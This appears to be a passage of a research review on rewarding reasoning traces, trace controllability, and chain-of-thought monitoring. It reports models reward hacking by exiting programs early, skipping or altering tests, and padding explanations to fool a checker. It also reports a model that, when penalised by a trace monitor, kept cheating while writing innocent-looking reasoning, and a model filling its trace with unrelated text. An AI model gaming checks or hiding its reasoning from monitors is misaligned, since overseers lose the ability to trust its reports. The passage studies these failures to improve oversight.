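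Another design rewards only correct answers with sound derivations. If only the careful pass qualifies, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A wrong answer can no longer earn credit for a good argument, but the lucky pass scores no better than the muddle, and fewer attempts are rewarded. *PRIME* (2026) describes training of this general kind, with GPT-OSS-120B judging whether the derivation is sound. Compared with checking answers alone, it raised average accuracy on difficult mathematics from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

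### Verifiable process supervision

The chess experiment by Kim and colleagues is the fullest test of rewarding claims that a program can check. They call the method verifiable process supervision. After the supervised fine-tuning described earlier, which teaches the model to state its claims in a fixed format, reinforcement learning on chess puzzles uses the reward

*R* = format reward + accuracy reward + *λ* × Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

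Here *r*ₖ is the score for one type of claim, *w*ₖ is that type's share of the trace reward, and *λ* is the overall trace weight, which Kim and colleagues set to 1. The shares sum to 1. The accuracy reward is graded, based on a small chess network's estimate of the probability of winning after the chosen move. A slightly weaker move with much better analysis can therefore earn a larger total reward.

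Seven scores make up the trace reward:

- **Win rate and advantage in pawns.** A claim within a small tolerance of the engine's figure gets full credit, and the score then falls in a straight line to zero. For win rates the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and the score reaches zero at 10. If the trace gives 87.03 per cent and the engine gives 82, the score is 1 − (5.03 − 0.1) ÷ (10 − 0.1), or about 0.50.
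- **Likely continuation.** The first four moves carry weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so an early mistake costs most.
- **Captures, checks and forced mates.** Captures and checks are right or wrong. A forced mate can earn partial credit if the number of moves is nearly right.
- **Consistency.** The model must choose the move to which its own trace gives the highest win rate.

A missing claim scores zero, so the model can't protect its score by saying less.

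The shares change during training. For each type of claim, the method keeps a running average *μ*ₖ of recent scores and sets

*w*ₖ ∝ exp((1 − *μ*ₖ) ÷ *T*)

where *T* controls how sharply the weights favour the weakest skill. A floor of 0.05 keeps any type from dropping out. All seven shares start at about 0.14. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and that share fell to the floor within 20 training steps. The share for continuations climbed to 0.24 by step 300, even though the model's score for them stayed below 0.05. That shows a weakness of the scheme, which directs most effort to the hardest skill whether or not the model can learn it. Adaptive shares made little difference after the usual fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a million positions, they reduced the average error in win rates from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points.

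Kim and colleagues applied the same method to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The GSM8K checker tests whether each written calculation is correct and whether the final answer matches the trace's conclusion. The table compares three stages or types of training. In it, "correct claims" refers to captures in chess and calculations in GSM8K.

| Task and model | Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct claims |
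|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | imitation only | 0.212 | 0.961 | 0.399 |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.721 | 0.215 |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | then outcome and checked claims | 0.536 | 0.978 | 0.615 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | imitation only | 0.446 | 0.821 | 0.638 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | then outcome reward | 0.760 | 0.621 | 0.658 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | then outcome and checked claims | 0.763 | 0.889 | 0.905 |

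The two rewards produced no meaningful difference in accuracy, but the traces differed greatly. In chess, consistency was already high after imitation, so rewarding checked claims mostly preserved it, but the traces also became more accurate. The average error in win rates rose from 0.31 to 0.45 with the outcome reward and fell to 0.22 with checked claims. The number of different moves analysed per position fell from 2.2 to 1.6 with the outcome reward and rose to 3.1 with checked claims.

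Part of the apparent collapse under outcome training comes from missing win rates rather than false ones. The evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. Qwen3-4B finished outcome training with an average error of exactly 100 points, a consistency of zero and an accuracy of 0.546, so it had almost certainly stopped stating win rates altogether. It had learned to choose good moves without them. This is still bad for anyone who wants to read the analysis.

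These scores also measure the claims that the reward trained, so some improvement was to be expected. Editing the traces was a better test. When Kim and colleagues reordered the win rates in a trace, the model trained on checked claims changed its final move in 94 per cent of positions, compared with 42 per cent for the model trained on outcomes. The answers of the model trained on checked claims therefore depended more on the trace. Training on consistency probably explains much of this, since it rewards the model for following its own numbers. Yu and colleagues got a similar effect by rewarding causal importance directly, but their reward did nothing to make the steps correct.

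Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the engine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of the trace. The resulting model tended to write informally, as if thinking out loud, and two other judging models rated its traces lower on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, the qualities GPT-4o-mini had been prompted to reward. Training with this judge also took about a quarter longer.

### The same comparison in other domains

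Five more experiments start from one model and compare an outcome reward with a reward that includes step checks. Three of them compare steps with a reference:

- Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VideoVera*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Existing annotations, such as the positions of objects or the times of actions, supply the correct steps. The trace score is 2*K* ÷ (*N* + *M*), where *N* and *M* are the numbers of steps in the model's trace and the reference trace, and *K* is the number that match in the right order.
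- Pronesti and colleagues trained a model to assess the risk of bias in medical trials. Official guidelines break the task into questions, such as whether the authors reported how they assigned patients to groups. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. The reward covers the choice of question, the answer to it and the final rating.
- Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. A step earns credit if its result matches a calculation in the reference solution, and a penalty discourages very long traces.

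Of the other two experiments, one uses a proof assistant and the other a learned scorer. In *VeriLogic*, Chen and colleagues reward the model's arguments for "true", "false" and "unknown" separately. Each argument earns a reward for reaching the right verdict and for agreeing with the final answer, and a further reward for any proof that Lean accepts. GRPO applies that reward only to the tokens of the argument that earned it. *VeriGate* uses a process reward model, but only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. It then assigns credit to the steps much as *DeepSeekMath* does.

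The table reports accuracy in per cent. The *VeriGate* figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Study and model | Outcome reward | With step checks | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 8B | 52.3 | 55.8 | Fully correct traces rose from 23.0 to 24.5 per cent |
| Pronesti and colleagues, 7B | – | F1 score up to 6.5 per cent higher | Better agreement between steps and rating |
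| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5B | 53.8 | 63.7 | Valid traces fell from 40 to 22 per cent |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | 92.7 | 93.7 | No separate figure |
| *VeriGate*, 1.5B | 24.8 | 27.8 | No figure against outcome reward |
| *VeriGate*, 7B | 42.0 | 43.6 | No figure against outcome reward |

Several headline figures from these studies are larger. *VeriGate* reports gains of about 20 and 12 per cent, but these are averages of the relative change on each benchmark. The 7B model's score on the AIME competition rose from 6.67 to 10 per cent, which is one more problem out of 30 but counts as a gain of nearly 50 per cent. In *VeriLogic*, the complete system reaches 96.5 per cent accuracy, but most of its lead doesn't come from rewarding separate arguments. Supplying the problems in formal notation raised accuracy from 80.7 to 90.0 per cent before any training, and letting the model repair its proofs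 at test time added the last 2.9 points. The rewards for separate arguments added 0.97 points, or around 16 of the 1,700 test questions.

VeriLogic also used random rewards as a control, and training with them raised accuracy from 90.0 to 91.9. Rewarding correct answers raised it by less than a point more than that. This test set leaves little room to measure the benefit of any reward.

### When step checks make answers more accurate

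In the two GSM8K experiments, step rewards added ten points for Palandye and colleagues but 0.3 points for Kim and colleagues, who used a model of similar size. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the checkers test different things. Kim and colleagues check only the arithmetic, so "12 × 3 = 36" passes even if the problem calls for adding 12 and 3. Palandye and colleagues check whether the result belongs to the solution. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the answer, so their step reward contains the outcome reward and adds partial credit for getting close.

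This also explains why their heaviest trace weights did not reduce accuracy. They combined the trace and outcome rewards 9 to 1, which equals a weight of 9 in the harbour example, and still reached 61.1 per cent. A trace that scores highly for matching the solution rarely misses the answer. In the harbour example, a trace can much more easily score highly and still reach a wrong answer.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Palandye and colleagues ran each version only once. When only a tenth of the reward was for steps, accuracy was 49.3 per cent, lower than with outcome reward alone. They suggest that the two rewards conflict, but ordinary variation between runs would also explain the lower accuracy.

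They claim in their abstract that step rewards produce more valid steps, but their measurements on 45 questions suggest the opposite. Only 22 per cent of traces were valid after training on steps alone, compared with 40 per cent after training on outcomes and 56 per cent before any training. The traces had grown long, with repeated steps and contradictions, so rewarding each correct calculation evidently didn't reward a coherent argument. Adding a small outcome reward raised validity to 60 per cent.

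Step checks also carry information about the answer in the medical and video tasks, so a model that learns the steps has largely learned the task. Once a model has answered the guideline questions correctly, the rules determine the medical rating. In most of the video tasks, the last required step gives the answer, such as the final direction or the order of events.

The video result still needs some caution. Its 3.5-point gain comes from training on all 27,000 examples. With 6,400 examples, the full reward scored 51.6 per cent, and a reward for format and answers scored 51.2. With 12,000, the full reward scored 50.5. Differences of two or three points between runs therefore seem normal. The evidence that the traces improved is firmer. On the 434 questions that both models answered correctly, 52.8 per cent of traces were fully correct with step rewards and 47.9 per cent without them.

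Step checks can also help when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. Before training, *VeriGate*'s smaller model failed every attempt on 46 per cent of the prompts from the MATH dataset and on 83 per cent of those from a harder collection. A process reward model can at least roughly estimate which of these failed attempts were more promising. Its use had to be restricted to such cases, because when its scores replaced the outcome reward on every problem, the smaller model's average fell from 24.8 to 10.0 per cent. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, which recentres the step scores of wrong answers so that fluent failures gain no general bonus. The method uses step scores only to compare responses within limits set by the outcome.

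Outcome rewards are also equal when every answer is right. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. The policy considers ten features of the request, and a program can list every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The trace score measures how well the features cited in the explanation match those sets. The model almost always got the decision right, so an outcome reward gave no signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the trace score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. Training with the exact trace reward raised the score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

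### When only the trace improves

In chess, the model could choose a strong move without working out the win rates, so rewarding accurate win rates improved the analysis but not the moves. Similarly, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76 per cent on GSM8K with about a third of its written arithmetic wrong. Both results fit Yu and colleagues' finding that outcome training seems to preserve only the reasoning a model needs.

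In the video experiment, by contrast, outcome training alone brought the share of fully correct traces to 23.0 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the original model and 15.0 per cent after imitation of the whole training set. The steps in these tasks lead to the answer, so rewarding the answer also improved the steps. Adding step rewards therefore raised the share by only another 1.5 points.

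A developer who wants better answers should therefore ask what new information the step checks give about the answer. If they give none, rewarding the trace will probably improve only the trace. That may still be worthwhile where people rely on the explanation, as in a chess tutor or a medical review. All these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A stronger model will be able to skip more of the steps, so I expect there will be more tasks where only the trace improves.

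### What the checks cost

Running the checks can add little training time. In the chess experiment, each training step took 630 seconds with checked claims and 610 without them. Producing the references takes more work. Kim and colleagues had the engine analyse 50,000 training puzzles in advance, and Ma and colleagues needed videos with detailed existing annotations. *Stop Summation* (2025) contrasts this kind of work with outcome rewards, which need only the final answer to each problem.

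A deterministic check is also no better than its reference answers. In the work of Pronesti and colleagues, the reference answers to the guideline questions came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, and people verified some of them. The rewards therefore depend on a neural model's judgment, even though, as the paper stresses, no neural judge is used during training. The paper's theorem that training favours correct reasoning assumes that correct reasoning earns more reward on average, so it can't show whether the references are good enough.

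Some methods obtain step rewards without the expense of new labels. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, hide or shuffle steps in existing solutions and reward a model for restoring them. A second phase of training then uses outcome rewards alone. They report an average relative increase of 9.86 per cent in single-attempt success on competition mathematics. *GRPO-VPS*, which is unrelated to the similarly named chess method, tracks how the probability the model assigns to the correct answer changes during its reasoning. Neither method tests whether a new step is true.

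Fixed schemas also penalise good reasoning that takes another form. With the video score, a trace that contains all four reference steps and two other true observations gets 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.8. On GSM8K, a correct solution by an unexpected method earns little credit if its intermediate results differ from the reference.

A model can also carry habits learned from a schema over to tasks where they don't belong. Ma and colleagues tested their model with step rewards on TOMATO, a separate benchmark of motion in videos. It scored 35.8 per cent, against 38.5 for the model trained on outcomes. Part of the loss came from questions about simple hand movements, where the model with step rewards answered 17 of 79 correctly and the model trained on outcomes answered 33. The model with step rewards sometimes split one movement into several, reporting "right, then left" when the correct answer was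 "left". It did 1.9 points better than the model trained on outcomes on another benchmark, SAW-Bench, and the two models' overall scores were equal on two more.

Loosening the schema brings back the risk of reward hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained their model with weaker checkers. One tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that listed nearly every feature would pass. The model learned to do this, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The damage was 0.218 in the original experiment, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions with other software and models.

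A checker that randomly misread 5 per cent of the features did little harm, but one that misread 15 per cent left the model worse than before training. A checker missing one rule of the policy did no measurable harm, because it still ranked most explanations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage was better predicted by how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations than by its average error. A developer can measure this rate before training begins.

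Claims about verifiable constraints are among the easiest to check. In the harbour request, for example, the answer itself supplies the references. But the trace score in the worked example is the share of claims that are true, so a model could inflate it by adding trivial ones. If the near miss added 16 trivially true claims, such as "the first sentence contains a letter", 19 of its 20 claims would be true and its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.95. The developer could prevent this by fixing the list of claims in advance, but that would add another rigid schema.

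## Can a model be trained to reason in a prescribed way?

A checker that looks for a fixed list of claims works only if the model writes that list. Kim and colleagues trained a model to do this by fine-tuning it on 10,000 chess traces in a single format, but that doesn't help someone who wants a different format for a different task. With the harbour request, a user might add, "In your reasoning, give each requirement its own line and quote the words that satisfy it." If the model doesn't follow this instruction, the checker can't check its reasoning, however good the answer is. Until recently, most models didn't follow such instructions.

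### How often models obey instructions about their traces

In October 2025, Kwon and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions about their reasoning traces. Their benchmark, ReasonIF, pairs each of 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with one such instruction. The six types of instruction are to reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, and use no commas. They tested six open models with between 14 and 671 billion parameters. For comparison, they also had each model write its reasoning in the main response, under the same instructions.

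Compliance averaged 57.3 per cent in the response and 15.6 per cent in the trace. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 78.7 per cent in the response and 25.0 per cent in the trace. No model produced a trace in capitals or in JSON. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every other model scored above 27 per cent on the language instructions. But 14 of those 52 instructions asked for English, so a model that ignored them and always reasoned in English would score 27 per cent.

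Compliance also tended to be lower on harder questions. For every model, Kwon and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy on a set of questions and compliance in the trace, including 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.86 for Qwen3-235B. The correlation stayed positive when they controlled for trace length. Each correlation rests on only five sets of questions, so the exact values mean little. The direction is still a concern, because people most want reasoning they can audit when the problems are hard.

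Kwon and colleagues tried two remedies. When they told a model that its trace had broken the instruction and let it try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45 per cent. Some of that gain arose only because second attempts were often shorter and so met the word limit anyway. They also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 traces edited to comply, which raised compliance from 11 to 27 per cent but lowered accuracy from 77 to 73 per cent. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44 per cent and accuracy fell to 68 per cent.

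### The first word of the trace

When a model fails to reason as instructed, it often does so before it has written anything of substance. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89 per cent as the first word of its reasoning trace. An instruction about the trace lowers this only to 99.40 per cent. For four instructions that a single token can break, such as writing in capitals or numbering every sentence, about 98 per cent of the failing traces broke the rule with their first word.

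The instruction makes compliant openings more probable, but their combined probability stays below 0.25 per cent, so the model almost never produces one. When Van Deventer and colleagues banned "Okay" and "Alright" as first words, Qwen3-32B's average compliance with eight instructions rose from 7.8 to 25.4 per cent. Adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 49.0 per cent. Neither change altered the model's weights, so it must already have been able to follow many of these instructions.

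The ban and similar interventions mostly improved compliance with instructions to add something to the trace or change its style. They helped less consistently with instructions to leave something out, such as a particular word. This difference matters when compliance is used to judge a model's ability to hide things.

### Training on the corrections alone

A training method published in November 2026 works directly on the point where the trace first goes wrong. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, call it edit-based training. It has five steps:

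1. The model responds to a question that comes with an instruction about the trace.
2. An editor finds the first place where the response breaks the instruction. Scripts handle capitals, commas and word limits, while GPT-5 handles languages, disclaimers and the harder JSON repairs.
3. The editor replaces as little text as it can. If the model would return to its original wording straight afterwards, the replacement grows by one token at a time until the model takes a different course. The average replacement is shorter than two tokens.
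4. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. If the trace still doesn't comply after ten edits, the researchers discard it.
5. Training makes the replacement tokens more probable. A separate penalty keeps the model's predictions for its own continuations close to those of the original model.

In one example, the model is told to reason in Chinese but answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor repeatedly swaps in a little Chinese until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then answers in Chinese too, and the editor makes a final edit to switch the answer to English. The model learns only these few corrections from the whole response.

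GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would penalize a whole trace for one forbidden comma, whereas editing the trace shows the model where the error is and what it should have written instead.

Yakovleva and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-32B. "Offline" edits come from a fixed set of responses by the original model, and "online" edits come from the model's current mistakes. The first three columns of numbers show compliance in per cent, and the last shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

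| Training | ReasonIF | New questions, same types of instruction | New types of instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the whole edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

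The clearest comparison is between offline edits and imitation of the whole edited traces, because both use the same text. Imitation trains almost entirely on words the model had written itself, and only a few tokens contain the change it is meant to learn. Offline edits concentrate training on those tokens and reached 87 per cent compliance, compared with 40 per cent for imitation. The penalty in step 5 explains little of the difference, since offline edits without it still reached 85 per cent.

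GRPO's result depended heavily on what the model could already do. Qwen3-32B never reasoned in JSON before training, so GRPO had no successful attempt to reinforce, and the model's score on that instruction stayed at zero. On a Nemotron model of similar size, GRPO raised overall compliance only from 8 to 13 per cent, while online edits, which don't need the model to succeed by chance first, raised it to 96 per cent.

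Imitating GPT-5 produced high compliance but lowered the score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and Qwen3's. Models do have recognisable styles. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) correctly identified which of two models had written a trace 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the models differed substantially in size, family or speciality. But they improved small Qwen3 models' accuracy on science questions by steering them towards the style of the largest Qwen3, so borrowing a style isn't always harmful.

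Edits caused a smaller loss, two to four points on the olympiad problems and about one point on the ReasonIF questions. The researchers measured both losses with the instruction about reasoning removed, so the figures show that training left the model's ordinary ability mostly intact, but not how much accuracy a model loses while following an instruction.

For anyone who wants a trace organised by constraint, the results on new types of instruction matter more than the 97 per cent. The new instructions asked the model to put a draft answer between tags, to divide its reasoning into four labelled sections, or to compare two approaches before choosing one. Online edits scored only 34 per cent on these, compared with 68 per cent for offline edits. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that online training increasingly concentrates on the last remaining errors in the six familiar types, while offline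 training keeps the full range of the original model's mistakes. Without the penalty, however, offline edits scored only 30 per cent on the new instructions, and testing only the familiar instructions would hardly have revealed the drop.

### A tidy review that misses the error

Yakovleva and colleagues then taught Qwen3-32B to produce a trace close to what a user making the harbour request might want. They instructed the model to draft an answer, review it with one line for each requirement, and revise it if any requirement fails. Each line must name the requirement, give specific evidence from the draft, and end with a pass or a fail. During training, the editor restored the layout when it broke down and corrected the content, for instance when a review passed a draft that should have failed.

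The original model never completed this procedure. After online training, the model followed it in 92 per cent of responses. Each training prompt placed one constraint on the output, such as a list of forbidden words, and the constraints were of three types. On IFEval prompts with one constraint of a type seen in training, accuracy rose from 85 to 96 per cent. About four points of the gain came from the training alone, which could be chance, and seven came from using the procedure. When prompts combined several constraints, accuracy on the types seen in training rose from 81 to 85 per cent. Accuracy on other types fell by about two points, which could also be chance.

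The model followed the prescribed layout 92 per cent of the time, but its reviews missed most errors, even though the editor had corrected bad reviews throughout training. The model flagged and revised only 18 per cent of the 631 first drafts that broke a constraint. Of those revisions, 62 per cent worked, so the procedure repaired about one faulty draft in nine. For most of the others, the trace contained an orderly review that had missed the violation. The experiment used one model and one training run, and a stronger model would probably catch more.

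### Measuring control over the trace

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, welcomes the inability that Kwon and colleagues treat as a defect. OpenAI was concerned that a model might reshape its trace when it knows someone is monitoring it. Researchers can't easily create every realistic motive for doing so, so OpenAI measured a simpler ability, which it calls controllability. This is the ability to follow a user's instructions about the trace.

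Its test suite, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or software repair with one instruction. The instructions resemble those in ReasonIF, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence, but some require the model to avoid keywords relevant to the problem. Across 13 models, the share of traces that complied ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the low scores.

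Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the benefit tapered off with size. Longer reasoning reduced control, as did reinforcement learning. The score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised scores on the instructions used to develop them, but barely raised them on new instructions.

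At the time, this looked like a trend that would help monitoring, since developers were making models reason for longer and training them harder. But a small amount of training could have the opposite effect. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for the evaluation organisation METR, fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each of following ReasonIF instructions, and their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian acknowledges that developers are unlikely to train for this on purpose. Still, so little data would hardly teach a new skill, which suggests that the models already had the ability. Ordinary development had also raised the scores of OpenAI's own models, from 2.6 per cent for GPT-5 to 6.0 for GPT-5.1 and 15.4 for GPT-5.2.

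Models released since then have much more control. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, OpenAI compares traces of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the share that complied was:

| Model | Traces that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover only question answering and one range of lengths, so they can't be compared with the scores from March. The increase between models in the same table is large enough to be clear without that comparison. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 also complied half the time on the eight instructions that Van Deventer and colleagues used, mostly with easy questions.

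Astra's control over its trace increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of traces. It has found that the increase is correlated with Astra's growing ability to answer without written reasoning.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the two abilities can combine. The models must name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something other than the question. GPT-5.5 debates the instruction at length and then reasons about the question anyway. Astra fills its trace with a description of sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gives the correct answer. Its trace complies fully with the instruction and contains no information about how it reached the answer.

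### A tool for auditors or a way round them?

Kwon and colleagues want models to obey instructions about their traces because a program can then check the traces for logic and consistency. They also expect obedience to reduce reward hacking within the trace. OpenAI calls low controllability "a feature, not a bug", reasoning that a model that can't keep a keyword out of its trace probably can't keep a plan out either. Both are describing the same ability, since a model that can write one line per requirement on request has some control over its trace and could use that control to leave something out.

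Low scores are reassuring only by inference from a proxy, as OpenAI acknowledges, and Van Deventer and colleagues weaken that inference further. Many of the instructions require an unusual first word, and models fail them because they nearly always begin in the same way. Concealing a plan doesn't require an unusual first word, so a model could score close to zero on instructions to write in capitals and still be able to omit a damaging detail halfway through its trace.

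High compliance scores are also ambiguous. Van Deventer and colleagues tested whether compliance across 12 models correlated with how well a monitor could identify the physics theorems a model had used. Models that were better at adding text or changing style tended to be easier to monitor (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at leaving out words or avoiding the first person tended to be harder to monitor (−0.55 and −0.37). Other monitoring tests gave weaker or mixed results, and 12 models are too few to settle the question. But these results are reason enough not to treat controllability as one quantity, since a single average would hide the skill that matters most for concealment.

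Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, found that training models to follow style instructions in their reasoning traces also made the traces less informative to monitors. Asking the models for transparency recovered much of the lost information.

Yakovleva and colleagues recognise that someone could use their method to suppress safety-relevant reasoning. They answer that this person would have to state the constraint and collect edits that illustrate it, and that others could inspect both. This is a fair defence as far as the training data is concerned, but it covers less of what happens after training, because a model that has learned to obey instructions it never saw in training can obey a harmful one without new edits. Their offline model obeyed harmless instructions it had not seen in training 68 per cent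 of the time.

Compliance rates can't distinguish a useful trace from a misleading one, since both would score 100 per cent. A more informative test would be to plant errors. For example, a researcher could give the model a harbour draft with a comma in the second sentence and see whether the review line for commas changes from a pass to a fail. A model that is really checking should fail the drafts with planted errors, while one that has learned only the layout will pass nearly everything. The 18 per cent detection rate is an early result of this kind, although the errors there were the model's own.

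The researcher could test whether the answer depends on the review by planting an error in the draft and, when the review misses it, editing the review to point it out. A model that uses its review should then revise the draft, while a model that has already settled on its answer may repeat it. The model has no good reason to ignore a corrected review, whereas it could reasonably ignore an edited plan that conflicts with the request.

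Neither test covers what the prescribed format leaves out. A trace could review all three harbour constraints accurately and still omit that the model had copied its description from a file it was told not to open. To check whether training causes such omissions, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training, at similar trace lengths, and measure how well a monitor detects behaviour that the instruction never mentions. They would also have to separate tasks the model can do silently from tasks that need written reasoning. Astra could describe a ceramic mug because it didn't need its trace to answer the question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can conceal the reasoning for a harder task inside unrelated text. An accurate trace in the prescribed format should therefore be stronger evidence on tasks that the model can't do silently.

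## What happens when the reasoning itself is rewarded for looking right?

When a reward depends on the trace, training favours whatever text the checker scores highly. A model can then learn to omit text that the checker penalises, which makes the trace less useful for detecting misconduct. It can also learn to fill the trace with text that scores highly for no good reason.

### Why an ungraded trace can reveal misconduct

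Korbak and colleagues expect a reasoning trace that isn't graded in training to reveal what training has removed from the model's answers. They compare the trace to a network's internal activations, which training also shapes by how well they lead to a good answer. The argument is weaker for ordinary models prompted to think step by step, because their reasoning is part of the output that developers trained to look helpful and harmless.

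OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the same situation in more human terms, saying that training teaches the model to treat the trace as a private space where it can think anything without punishment. Korbak and colleagues' argument requires only that the reward doesn't depend on what the trace contains, not that the model has any such belief.

They give two reasons why a plan to misbehave might appear in a trace. The model may be unable to carry out the plan on a hard task without writing it down, and on an easier task it may write it down out of habit. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, suggest how training could strengthen the habit. Language models learn from human text, in which people who write that they will skip some tests usually do skip them. Writing the plan therefore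 makes the model more likely to cheat, and if cheating is rewarded, training reinforces the plan too.

Written reasoning is a much better safeguard when the model needs it to do the task than when the model writes it out of habit, since further training can remove a habit. For the same reason, Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety on tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

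### OpenAI's coding experiments

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published two experiments in March 2025. In the first, they monitored a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini during reinforcement learning. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. It discovered two cheats that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

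A weaker model, GPT-4o, served as two monitors for cheating, one that saw only the monitored model's actions and final outputs and one that also saw its reasoning trace. The researchers scored the monitors against a reference from simple text searches, which could find both cheats after the fact. Recall is the share of real cheats that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that match a cheat in the reference.

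| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, combined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Trace as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of misbehaviour, while the text searches covered only these two cheats. The monitor with access to the trace also caught cheats specific to one problem, such as reading the expected values out of the test files. When the researchers fixed the bugs behind the two widespread cheats, the cheating rate fell quickly.

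The second experiment tested what happens when the monitor becomes part of the reward. Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model to repair small codebases with some failing tests. The prompt told the model not to change the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. A program counted a solution as cheating if all the tests passed as submitted but at least one failed after the program restored the original tests.

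When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more as training went on. Its reasoning trace showed the cheating openly, and by halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace caught almost every cheat.

The researchers then trained another copy of the model, rewarding it only when it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy wrote more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. The model discussed reasonable ways to fix the software in its traces, then altered a test.

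Developers can also use a monitor without training the model against it, by discarding any solution the monitor flags and asking the model for another. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per problem. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the original model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted solutions but stayed low among the original model's. The drawback of discarding solutions was that, by the middle of training, the original model often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

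These cheats were simple, and a monitor that could see the altered tests would have caught many of them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that more complex cheats may be harder to carry out without reasoning about them in writing. That difficulty has probably decreased since 2025, as models have become able to do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning.

### Why the penalty led to silent cheating

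The stricter reward made open cheating unprofitable but left silent cheating profitable. Let *q* be the probability that honest work passes the tests, *s* the probability that a silent cheat passes them, and *d* the probability that the monitor flags a silent cheat. Ignoring false alarms, silent cheating earns more on average than honest work when

*s* × (1 − *d*) > *q*

Suppose honest work passes 40 per cent of the time, cheating always passes, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of open cheats and 10 per cent of silent ones. The average rewards are then 0.4 for honest work, 0.05 for open cheating and 0.9 for silent cheating.

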